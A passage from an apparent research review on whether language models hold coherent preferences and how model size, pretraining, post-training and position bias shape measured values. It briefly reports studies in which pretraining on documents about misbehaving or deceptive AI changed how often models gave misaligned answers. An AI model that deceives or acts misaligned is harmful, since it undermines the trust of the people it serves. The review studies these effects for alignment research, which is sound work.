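Yu and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect a model's answers. They pushed each model's activity along a direction while it completed a moral questionnaire, and in 68 of 70 cases the answers shifted steadily with the strength of the push. Post-training changed the size of this effect. After post-training, a push of the same relative strength had about 20 times as much effect as before on Mistral 7B and about 3.5 times as much on Llama 3.1 8B, but only a quarter to half as much on the Qwen models.

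This suggests a model can encode a moral concern that has little influence on its answers until later training strengthens the connection. Part of the increase in Mistral and Llama may have occurred simply because base models are often poor at answering questionnaires, but that can't explain why the Qwen models became less responsive.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a related idea, the Persona Selection Model, which holds that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many characters with different values, and that the assistant is drawn from these characters. If so, fine-tuning can change a model's stances quickly because it mostly selects a character the model can already imitate.

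The idea may also help explain an odd result from Tice and colleagues. After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI gave fewer misaligned answers than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. A model that can already recognise misbehaviour could learn to avoid it. This explanation is tentative, because there was only one run and adding such documents later in pretraining could leave a lasting increase in misaligned answers.

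The effects of the two stages overlap, since post-training can also change what a model encodes. In *The Value Axis* (2026), researchers trained 50 models, each to pick one word over random alternatives. The word's score on an internal measure of value then rose compared with the change for 49 other words that the model hadn't learned to prefer, even when the word appeared in ordinary sentences. Pretraining can also affect what a model expresses after post-training, as it did in the models pretrained on text about well-behaved AI.

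The most plausible way to reconcile these findings is that pretraining supplies the distinctions and some initial leanings, while post-training changes which leanings appear in answers on the subjects its examples cover. In the experiments on AI behaviour, few post-training examples covered deception by an AI, so the earlier leaning survived. WildChat and Alpaca contained many answers on the political topics in the test, so fine-tuning had more opportunity to change the models' answers.

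Comparing the stages directly would require teaching a model the same thing in each, which is hard to do. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares training on ordinary documents about compassion with training on questions and answers of similar content. One model was trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens of documents and the other on only about 0.19 million tokens of questions and answers, so a difference between them could come from the amount of text as well as its form.

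### The reply from those who stress size

Someone who thinks size is necessary can accept nearly all of this, because text and training may decide which values a model has once it is large enough to have any. Tice and colleagues used models with 6.9 billion parameters, Yu and colleagues used models with at least 7 billion, and the smallest Llama in the comparison with Gemma had 1 billion. None of these experiments shows that values can form in a model with 100 million parameters. The OLMo probes don't show this either, because they tested what a model with 1.5 billion parameters encodes rather than what it chooses.

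This reply successfully defends the claim that some minimum size is necessary. It does much less to support the claim that size explains a model's values, since the two copies of Llama have opposite stances on abortion. A supporter could say that size explains why a model has values at all and training explains which values it has, but the claim about size would need evidence from models too small to have any.

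Within the range tested, larger models didn't reliably make clearer moral distinctions. Yu and colleagues found the clearest ones in the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, one of their smallest models, ahead of a Llama model ten times as large. This shows that differences in training or design can outweigh a large difference in size, but not that size has no effect, because the models came from different families.

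A better test would be to repeat the experiment on AI behaviour using much smaller models. Training a model with 100 million parameters on the same text would take about 300 hours of processor time instead of 20,000, so researchers could repeat each kind of run several times and see whether opposite documents produced opposite choices.

One of Tice and colleagues' less successful experiments gives the size claim some support. They trained models on fiction about admirable AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but these stories reduced misaligned answers much less than the tailor-made documents did. One possible reason is that most of a novel is plot, scenery and other characters. Another, which the researchers also suggest, is that a model with 6.9 billion parameters can't easily apply lessons from low-stakes stories to high-stakes decisions. If the second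 explanation is right, size may limit what a model can learn from human writing in particular, since most of what people write about values is more like a novel than a document matched to a test. Training a larger model on the same stories would help decide between the two explanations.

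## The view that coherent preferences have not been shown at any size

Sceptics doubt that any language model has coherent preferences. If they are right, we can't yet say how large a model must be to have them. In *Incoherent Values?*, Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Seth Lazar support this view with a test of whether a model's choices respond sensibly when an outcome gets better. They tested 16 configurations, mostly models with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off, and even the best failed about a fifth of the time.

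### Seven grades of the same outcome

The fitted utilities in *Utility Engineering* predicted choices between new pairs of outcomes, but those outcomes came from the same list used to fit the utilities. Ajayi and colleagues asked whether a model's preferences extend to outcomes outside the list. A model that prefers a working generator to a weekend holiday, and an excellent generator to a working one, should also prefer the excellent generator to the holiday. If it picks the holiday, its preferences are circular.

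To build the test, the researchers took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and had Claude Opus 4.6, a large model from Anthropic, write three worse and three better versions of each. This gave seven grades per outcome, with the original as the fourth. After several checks, 100 outcomes remained. The researchers paired every grade with each of 30 fixed statements on other subjects and asked each model 20 times per pair which it would prefer, ten times in each order, for a total of 420,000 answers per model.

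For one outcome and one comparison statement, the answers give a curve of seven choice rates, where $p_1$ is the share of the 20 answers that favour the worst grade and $p_7$ the share that favour the best. The curve passes only if it never falls:

$$p_1 \le p_2 \le p_3 \le p_4 \le p_5 \le p_6 \le p_7$$

Each model produces 3,000 curves, and its score is the percentage that pass. Here are two possible curves for the generator, given as the number of times out of 20 that a model picks it over the holiday:

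| Grade of generator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 | Pass |
| Second model | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 | Fail |

The second model fails because it picks the fourth grade 50% of the time and the fifth, which is better, only 45% of the time. One more answer in favour of the fifth grade would have made it pass. The test is strict, and a program that tossed a coin for every answer would pass only about 0.2% of the time.

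### Reasoning and size in the GPT-5.4 family

OpenAI sells GPT-5.4 in three versions, and Ajayi and colleagues tested each with and without reasoning.

| Version | Curves that pass without reasoning | Curves that pass with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Mini does best in both columns. Moving from Nano to the standard version adds 16 percentage points, while turning on reasoning in Nano adds 33, so in this family reasoning made more difference than choosing the bigger product.

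That isn't quite the same as making more difference than size. OpenAI doesn't publish parameter counts for these versions, so their names only suggest which are larger. The smaller versions may also have learned from larger ones. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this kind of distillation could make a model more coherent than its teacher, but they didn't test this.

The reasoning results have a weakness too. The researchers limited replies in the reasoning runs to 150 tokens for GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini and 200 for the standard GPT-5.4, compared with 3,000 for other companies' models. They dropped any reply without a readable answer. If the limit cut off longer reasoning, the scores would come mostly from questions the models settled quickly. Outside the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning raised the score of Opus 4.6 by only 4 points and that of Nemotron 3 Super by 2, and lowered that of GLM-4.5 from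 79.5% to 70.7%.

The open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are more informative about size. Without reasoning, Ministral 3B scored 58.2%, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0% and Nemotron 3 Super, with 120 billion parameters, scored 71.9%. The scores rise with size, but with only three models, each from a different company, we can't tell whether size is the reason. The rise is also small, and Ministral, with 3 billion parameters, did about as well as the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning. If this test is the right measure of coherence, a small model's preferences are about as coherent as a leading model's.

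The base version of GLM-4.5, the only model in the test without post-training, had the lowest score, 10.1%. This suggests that post-training supplies most of the coherence and human text very little, but the researchers scored the base model by the probabilities it gave to the two answers, not by its replies. The test allows neighbouring points on a curve to be equal, and exact ties are common among counts out of 20 but rare among probabilities, so the base model may have failed because of tiny dips. The paper also contradicts itself by describing these curves as having a strong trend in the wrong direction while reporting a significant rising trend in 87.4% of them.

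### Small dips and flat curves

A model with a low score may still respond to how good an outcome is. Each curve has six steps from one grade to the next. If the steps were independent, the average score of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of the steps rose or stayed level.

The paper's less strict measures confirm that the grades affect the models' choices. Ajayi and colleagues compared each curve with the closest one that never changes direction, and the fit averaged 0.93, where 1 is perfect. They found a significant rising trend in 77.2% of curves. They also used part of each model's choices to predict the rest, and including the grade improved the predictions for 95.1% of the combinations of model and outcome. When they showed two grades of the same outcome side by side, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

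Flat curves create the opposite problem, because the test passes any curve that doesn't fall. A program that always answered "A" would score 50% at every grade and pass every time. Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest score in the test, at 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves show a significant rise, the lowest share of any configuration. A model that would take even the worst generator over the holiday has no room to show that it likes a better one more, so a flat curve isn't necessarily a fault, but it isn't evidence of coherent preferences either.

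This also casts some doubt on the benefit of reasoning. In all three GPT-5.4 versions, reasoning increased the share of curves that pass but reduced the share that rise significantly (from 86.1% to 76.8% for Nano). Part of the improvement may come from curves that became flat rather than from more orderly choices. A better score would count only curves that both pass and rise significantly.

### Whether the grades are right

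A dip is evidence of incoherence only if the higher grade really is better. Opus 4.6 wrote the grades, human reviewers picked out 35 sets for revision, and another model, GPT-5.5, made the final checks. To keep a set, the researchers required GPT-5.5 to prefer the higher grade at least 95% of the time and to put all seven grades in the intended order. GPT-5.5 also judged whether each step changed only the intended property. On that check, 9 of the 146 sets clearly passed, 22 clearly failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive sets unless they failed another check. Some dips may therefore occur because a "better" version introduced something that made the tested model prefer it less.

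Ajayi and colleagues reply that the models' own choices support the grades, since the models nearly always pick the better of two versions. This is a good reply to the charge that the order is arbitrary, but it is less convincing for neighbouring grades that are nearly equal in value. The difference between two similar sentences stands out when they are side by side, but it may hardly matter when a model compares either of them with a holiday. The researchers accept that models may be unable to tell some neighbouring grades apart.

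Ajayi and colleagues also collected no answers from people, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores. They say that a score near 100% in every subject would substantially strengthen the case for coherent values, but people might fall well short of that. The results therefore support the conclusion that models' choices are less orderly than the fitted utilities made them look, but not that models lack preferences in the sense that people have them.

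### Answers that change with the question

Sceptics can also point to surveys of models' values, where the answer often depends on how the question is presented. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) gave models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families three sets of factual questions and three opinion surveys, including the World Values Survey. They presented each question in many versions that should have had the same answer, and measured consistency as the share of versions that received the model's most common answer.

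| Change to the question | Consistency, factual questions | Consistency, opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms for some words | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Instruction reworded | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Labels such as A and B replaced | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Layout changed | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Options reordered | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Rewording the instruction did little harm, but the order of the options apparently had a very large effect. The last row may exaggerate this effect, since it is hard to believe that models that usually answer factual questions correctly would so often change their answers when the options are reordered. Kamal and colleagues explain how they matched replaced labels to their original meanings, but are less clear about whether they did the same for reordered opinion options. If they compared letters instead of content, a model that chose the same opinion each time would look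 inconsistent.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found a smaller effect. Reversing the order of the options in World Values Survey questions changed 14.3% of answers from Claude Sonnet and 22.6% from the smaller Claude Haiku. The models were predicting how particular people would answer, so the changes aren't direct evidence about the models' own values. Kamal and colleagues don't report parameter counts, so their study can't show whether larger models answer more consistently.

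Large models' answers also depend on how a question is formatted. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 opinion questions to five large models, including Llama 3.1 405B. Reversing the response scale, or asking for the full text of an answer instead of its number, often shifted the average answer by more than the typical difference between countries.

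Khan and colleagues also repeated the *Utility Engineering* comparison of lives in different countries. GPT-4o valued lives unequally when a four-point scale required it to favour one country. When the researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. They conclude that the forced choice largely produces the preference it is supposed to measure.

The neutral answers are a serious objection to the exchange rates between lives, but they aren't decisive. Post-training may have taught GPT-4o that equality is the acceptable answer, in which case it is stating a preference that its other choices don't reflect. Someone who was truly indifferent would also have no reason to consistently favour the same countries when forced to choose. The forced choices may reflect a weak preference that the model doesn't act on when it can give a neutral answer.

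Some rankings are more stable. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) had eight models choose between films. Rankings from repeated runs correlated at 0.83 to 0.93, and those of the four larger models correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 across rewordings of the question. GPT-5.4 Nano, which did badly on the graded outcomes without reasoning, had the most stable rankings across runs. Film may be an easy subject because the training text contains many critics' verdicts.

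### Preferences that belong to a character

Sceptics also argue that a model might give coherent answers without having preferences of its own. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a simulator that can produce many characters. Its training text contains misers, saints and rogue robots, and the model continues a conversation in whichever voice fits the words so far. On this view, a stated preference belongs to the character the model is playing rather than to the model itself.

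The game of twenty questions illustrates the role-play account. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object doesn't have to settle on one. It can make each answer fit the previous ones, so several objects remain possible throughout. If the player gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well. On the role-play account, the same is true of a character. The conversation narrows the possible characters, but the model needn't have settled on one beforehand.

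Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the simulator itself has no beliefs, preferences or goals. If so, the question about size becomes how large a model must be to play a character whose choices fit together. Larger models might do this better simply because they are better at staying in character. Coherence could then rise with scale, as it did in *Utility Engineering*, without the model having values of its own. But the distinction between having values and playing a character who has them may not matter much in practice. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that it starts to look moot once role-play can affect the world, for example through email.

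If the role-play account is right, a model's preferences should change with the part it is playing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found some evidence of this by having five models make the same choices with no setting, or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, because saving lives stayed above winning money and money above debt. But 60.8% of outcomes moved significantly in at least one comparison of settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest.

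The researchers call Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B the least, but outcomes moved about as far in Claude's rankings as in Llama's (2.6 places on average against 2.7). More of Claude's changes were statistically significant, perhaps because its answers were less noisy. Claude's exchange rates did vary more than Llama's. The researchers excluded models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters because they assumed these lacked coherent preferences, so the study can't test that assumption.

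A language model may have several sets of preferences, rather than one or none. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models with 7 billion to 35 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to choose which of two people a runaway car would hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

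They tested whether noise could explain the inconsistencies, using a rule that holds if a model has one ranking and every item is equally noisy. If the model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Nearly all the models broke this rule significantly more often than noise would explain, even with the wording and order fixed. This counts against the idea that small models have a clear ranking and make random mistakes. It counts less against *Utility Engineering*, which lets some outcomes be noisier than others, because a model with unequal noise can break the rule without preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

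A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted a model's choices better than a single ranking. By this method, DeepSeek-R1 14B had the equivalent of almost five rankings in the car dilemmas and Gemma 4 31B had one. The number didn't fall steadily with size, since Qwen 3.6 35B had nearly three and Gemma 3 12B about two. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the rankings come from the many authors and annotators behind the training data. However, OLMo 3 7B also had almost five rankings by this method when it answered which US city has more people. Differences in values can't explain that result, so some of the apparent rankings may be patterns of error.

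### The default character of a trained assistant

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models. One can reply that post-training gives a model a stable character, whose preferences can be treated as the model's own. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for such a character in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, recorded its average internal activity in each role, and found the directions along which this activity differed most between roles.

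The main direction was very similar in all three models. It ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, with the models' ordinary assistant character almost at the reviewer and consultant end. When the researchers pushed a model's activity away from the assistant, it became more willing to adopt another identity. The default character is therefore a real feature of these models and measurably affects what they do. The main directions were also nearly identical in the base version of Gemma, which fits the Persona Selection Model's claim that the assistant is drawn from characters learned in pretraining.

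Sceptics can accept this and still question how stable the character is. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, often made the models drift away from it, and Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to their default character. They measured character in general and did not test whether the assistant's choices fit one ranking. A model, like many people, can have a recognisable character and still be inconsistent. Since all three models have at least 27 billion parameters, the experiment doesn't show whether a much smaller model could have an equally stable character.

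## Whether small models lack preferences or fail to express them

The evidence that coherence rises with size comes from forced-choice tests, as does most of the sceptics' evidence against coherent preferences. A small model that does badly on such a test may have no preferences, or it may have preferences that it can't express in the required form. The four views disagree about which explanation is right, the first of three points that divide them. If small models do badly mostly because they can't express their preferences, then part of the rise in coherence is just an improvement in answering questions.

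Suppose a model has to choose between "A. Keep a promise to help a friend move house" and "B. Go to the cinema". It must read both options, compare them, follow the instruction to reply with only a letter, and work out which letter goes with the option it favours. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) calls this last step symbol binding. Symbol binding has nothing to do with values, but a model that can't do it will look indifferent even if it has a preference.

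### How answering "A" hides a preference

When testers present each pair in both orders and average the results, a model that always answers "A" scores 50%, just as a model with no preference would.

Now suppose a model always prefers keeping the promise, but follows this preference in only 30% of its answers and says "A" in the rest. When the promise is option A, the model picks it every time. When the promise is option B, the model picks it 30% of the time. The average is 65%, which looks like a weak preference even though the underlying one never wavers. In general, a model that follows its preference in a share $f$ of its answers scores

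$$\frac{1+f}{2}$$

The problem is visible when the two orders are scored separately. A model with a weak preference and no position bias would score about 65% in each order, not 100% in one and 30% in the other.

This kind of position bias hides the strength of a preference more than its direction. If the model answered ten times in each order, as in *Utility Engineering*, it would choose the promise more often than the cinema in about 97% of such comparisons and tie in the rest. The bias would therefore make a small model look indecisive, but it wouldn't produce the cycles that were more common in smaller models. Those require random errors as well, or a real lack of ordering.

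A stronger position bias can also hide which option a model prefers. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) treats position bias as a bonus added to the score of whichever option is in the favoured place. If the bonus is larger than the difference in value between the options, a model that always picks the higher total will pick the option in the favoured place in both orders, and so choose each option 50% of the time.

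When choices are probabilistic, some of the preference remains detectable despite position bias. Suppose a model without this bias would pick the promise 73% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, of 1. If position bias adds 3 to the log-odds of whichever option is listed first, the log-odds of picking the promise become 4 when it comes first and −2 when it comes second, or 98% and 12%. Those percentages average 55%, close to indifference, but the log-odds average 1, which corresponds to the original 73%. Researchers who can see a model's probabilities can therefore correct for this kind of bias if it adds the same amount in both orders.

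*Utility Engineering* argues instead that a model may answer "A" in both orders because it is indifferent between the options. As evidence, it reports that fitted utilities predicted new choices better when they averaged the two orders. But averaging removes the effect of position whatever causes it, so predictions would also improve if the model had a preference but failed to express it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position bias mattered mostly when the two options were close in value, which seems to be better evidence of indifference. However, a fixed bonus for one position would also produce this pattern, since it can change the choice only when the options are close.

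### Position bias in small and large models

Researchers can use questions with right answers to check whether a model knows something that its choice of answer letter doesn't show. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight chat models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to choose between a correct answer and a made-up one. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% when the correct answer came first and 0.5% when it came second. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, did better when the correct answer came second, scoring 80.2% compared with 18.8% when it came first.

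Abbas and colleagues also scored the models by the probability they gave to the text of each answer. SmolLM2-135M got 47.6% this way, so its position bias wasn't hiding any knowledge on these questions. The bias did hide knowledge on easier science questions, where SmolLM2-135M, SmolLM2-360M and TinyLlama scored at chance when they had to give a letter but did better when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers themselves.

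Parameter count doesn't fully explain which models can use letters. Qwen2.5 0.5B did better on the science questions with letters than without them, while TinyLlama, which is about twice as large, couldn't use them at all. Abbas and colleagues also found that compressing models by storing their parameters at 4-bit precision, which doesn't change the number of parameters, significantly changed how often each of the eight models picked the first option, by up to 11 percentage points.

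Li, Li and colleagues (2026) covered a much wider range of model sizes in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They put the correct answer to every MMLU question in each of the four positions in turn and measured the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst positions.

| Model | Total parameters | Gap with no examples | Gap with five examples | Gap with step-by-step reasoning |
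|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 30 billion | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 685 billion | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.6 trillion | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Not published | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

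Li and colleagues conclude that greater size significantly reduces position bias. The smallest model has the largest gap in the first two columns, and reasoning removes most of it. Above 8 billion parameters, though, there is no steady trend without reasoning, and Qwen3 235B has nearly twice the gap of Qwen3 8B when neither sees examples. Knowledge could also explain part of the improvement. A model that knows the answer will pick it wherever it appears, so position can affect fewer answers from a model that knows more. Choices between outcomes have no right answer, so position bias may be worse there than these figures suggest.

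Position bias isn't confined to small models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a study of whether models favour text written by other models, reports that Llama 3.1 70B picked the first of two product descriptions 92% of the time in one set of comparisons. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that when models write multiple-choice questions, larger ones can be more biased about where they put the right answer. Writing questions is a different task from answering them, but the finding counts against the idea that position bias simply fades with size.

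### Ways round the problem

The most direct alternative to asking for a letter is to compare the probabilities a model gives to whole answers. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested this on 13 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, they prompted each model to answer "1" or "2" to indicate which of two sentences was more grammatical, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and the same sentence ending in "chairs", and they presented the sentences in both orders. They also compared the probabilities each model gave to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities generally gave better results than prompting, and its advantage tended to be greater in smaller models.

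The Pythia and OLMo models were exceptions. They scored close to chance at every size when they had to answer "1" or "2", even though the largest Pythia has 12 billion parameters. Hu and Frank suggest that Pythia's shorter training may explain its unusual results, but OLMo 7B had trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. In two other tasks, word prediction and analogies, OLMo 7B showed its abilities earlier in training when tested with the easier method. A model of fixed size can therefore appear to gain an ability when it has only become better at showing it.

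The score for a whole answer can depend on the length and familiarity of its wording. If a model gives every word a probability of 0.3, a two-word option has a probability of 0.09 and an eight-word option about 0.00007. Dividing the log probability by the number of words removes this difference, but an option that contains a stock phrase may then score high because the later words are easy to predict. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring whole answers with scoring option letters in 22 models and found that neither method was always better. On MMLU, letters gave an average accuracy of 63.6% and whole answers 40.1%. On a test of how everyday scenes continue, letters gave 34.4% and whole answers 70.8%. Lee and colleagues argue that letters suit questions that require comparing the options. Choosing between outcomes requires such a comparison, so scoring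 each outcome alone could miss a preference as well as reveal one. A high probability may also mean only that people often write the sentence.

Averaging a model's answers over different option orders and question wordings keeps a result from depending on one odd order or phrasing. But if the model mostly ignores what the options say, averaging can make a habit of choosing by position look like balanced opinion. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. All the models favoured the letter "A", and those with a few billion parameters or fewer did so most strongly. Averaged over the possible orders, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options at every model size.

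This seems to count against hidden preferences, because adjusting for order didn't uncover any. The evidence is weak for the smallest models, since a model that always answers "A" must end up with an even spread after that adjustment. It is stronger for larger models, whose answers depended less on the letter. However, the survey asks about things like sex and health insurance, and there is no particular reason for a base model trained on the writing of millions of people to give one person's answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that models' answers to other surveys were more evenly spread than those of any human population they compared.

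It is better to report the two orders separately. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* does this by counting how often a model makes the same choice in both orders and calculating preferences from those choices alone. This leaves out close calls, so the remaining preferences may look stronger than average. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), which uses 18 value dilemmas, excludes DeepSeek from a comparison between languages because its answers depended on position. This avoids mistaking a fixed habit of choosing by position for a balanced set of values.

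Probes don't require a small model to answer questions. They can show that the model internally represents the distinction between good and bad that it would need to make a choice, but not that it uses this distinction. The researcher also supplies the labels that define good and bad.

Light fine-tuning can teach a model how to answer test questions, but the training answers might also teach it what to prefer. It would be safer to train on neutral questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, with the correct answer appearing equally often in each position. Researchers could then ask about values without having shown the model any examples of valued outcomes.

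### Moral judgements without human labels

Another way to avoid teaching a model the answers is to let it label the examples itself. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) did this with four base models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 13B and Llama 3.1 70B. It used Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for a set of labels in which the model can easily predict each one from the others.

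The method starts with a few claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and labels them true or false at random. It then proposes a label for another claim, or a new label for an old one, and removes contradictions, such as labels implying that A is more pleasant than B and B more pleasant than A. If $y_i$ is the label for claim $x_i$, and $D_{-i}$ stands for all the other labelled claims, the method looks for labels that make this sum as large as possible while penalising contradictions:

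$$\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i})$$

The search keeps changes that improve the score and sometimes keeps ones that don't, which makes it less likely to get stuck on a poor set of labels. It uses no human judgements, although people wrote the claims and their judgements later serve as the answer key.

On 2,024 everyday moral claims, Llama 3.1 8B did barely better than chance when it answered each claim separately, even with a prompt that earlier researchers had optimised for base models. With the new method, all four models matched the human labels at least 81% of the time. The gains on ETHICS varied by subject.

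| ETHICS subject and model | Claims answered separately | Labels found together |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense morality, Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Common-sense morality, Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Duties and justice, Llama 3.1 8B | About 58% | 80% |
| Utilitarianism, Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism, Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism, Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 82% |

These large gains required no new parameters or human labels, so ordinary prompting must have failed to elicit much of what the models had learned. They also changed how small and large models compared. Mistral 7B did about as well as Llama 3.1 70B on the everyday claims, though not on utilitarianism. But within the Llama family, the larger model was still about 12 percentage points ahead on ETHICS, even with better elicitation.

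The method could settle on another coherent pattern, such as whether a claim contains unpleasant words. Alizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that methods based only on consistency have this weakness, and requiring the labels to predict one another reduces the weakness but doesn't eliminate it. The models may also have seen some of the answers in pretraining, because both benchmarks draw on material that was public by 2021. The study gives good evidence of hidden moral knowledge in models with 7 billion parameters, but it tested nothing smaller and doesn't show that the models prefer what they label as right.

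### Training a small model to choose

*Geometry of Values* (Agarwal and Choudhury, 2026) provides evidence about smaller models' choices, using 12,000 two-option dilemmas, 4,000 for each of three conflicts: honesty against justice, justice against autonomy, and autonomy against honesty. In one dilemma, a teenager must decide whether to tell their parents that a younger sibling has been lying about homework. GPT-4o wrote the dilemmas, and a Gemini model checked them and proposed edits to about a third.

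Before training, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B chose each value about half the time and mostly picked whichever option came first. Agarwal and Choudhury then trained them with LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of added weights. For each conflict between values, they used 3,200 examples to train the model to favour one value, with the options in random order. They never stated in the prompt which value to favour. The trained models made the intended choice more than 98% of the time on new dilemmas from the same source, and more than 90% of the time on 60 dilemmas written by people.

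This shows that a model with about a billion parameters can apply a stable policy for choosing between values to situations it hasn't seen. The human-written dilemmas make it less likely that the model had only learned GPT-4o's phrasing, but there were only 20 per conflict, so a single dilemma changes a score by five points. The results also don't show a coherent ordering of values, because the policy covers only one conflict at a time. If one model held all three preferences, it would favor honesty over justice, justice over autonomy, and autonomy over honesty, which is circular.

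They also don't show that the model got its policy from ordinary text. The labels determined which value it favoured, and Agarwal and Choudhury also trained models to favour the opposite values. The model may have learned to recognise the honest option during pretraining, or it may have learned much of that from the 3,200 examples too. As with Bebeshka, giving the same training to a network with random parameters would help distinguish these possibilities.

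Agarwal and Choudhury attribute the original models' behaviour mainly to an inability to reason about ethics. Trouble with the answer format would look the same, and their own analysis suggests that it was part of the problem. They tried to reverse a model's policy by reversing all the weight changes from its training, but the result was gibberish. So they took two models trained on opposite policies, with weight changes $\Delta_{+}$ and $\Delta_{-}$, and averaged the changes to estimate what both had learned about following the instructions:

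$$\Delta_{\text{instr}} = \frac{\Delta_{+}+\Delta_{-}}{2}$$

When they kept this part and reversed only the rest of a trained model's changes, the 1B model switched to the opposite value, with at least 80% of the accuracy that full training achieved, and at least 93% for justice against autonomy. Training had apparently added both a better way of answering and a policy, which were at least partly separable. But combining a policy of A over B with one of B over C didn't produce A over C, so the learned policies didn't form a ranking.

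### Telling the two explanations apart

A decisive experiment would start with base models of several sizes trained on the same human text. Researchers would use only neutral questions to teach each model to answer with a letter, and check that it could answer new neutral questions correctly with the answer options in either order. Then they would ask it to choose between valued outcomes.

If, after this training, the small models favoured the same outcomes in both orders and in different wordings, and one ranking predicted their choices in new pairs, they would have had preferences earlier but failed to express them. If they could reliably pick the larger number in either position but still chose randomly between saving a life and receiving a kayak, a lack of preferences would be the better explanation. The researchers would also need to give the same training to versions of the models pretrained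 on text without statements about what is good or bad. If those versions made the same choices, the preferences wouldn't have come from such statements.

A less demanding test could use the weights that Agarwal and Choudhury separated. Adding only $\Delta_{\text{instr}}$ to the original 1B model should improve its answers without giving it either policy, because the opposite policies roughly cancel in the average. If the two sets of training were evenly balanced and the model still consistently favoured, say, honesty over autonomy, that would suggest it had this leaning before anyone trained it to choose.

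## Whether size acts as a threshold or by degrees

The four views also disagree about whether size acts as a threshold or by degrees. If models need a minimum size to have preferences, a measure of preference should stay flat as parameter count grows and then jump, whereas it should rise gradually if size only helps. Coherence rose gradually in *Utility Engineering*, but researchers have reported sudden jumps in other abilities, including a moral ability at 22 billion parameters.

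### A slow trend in driving dilemmas

Takemoto tested 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters on dilemmas from the Moral Machine. In that online experiment, people from 233 countries and territories made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. The dilemmas vary nine factors, such as whether the characters are young or old, humans or pets, and crossing legally or illegally.

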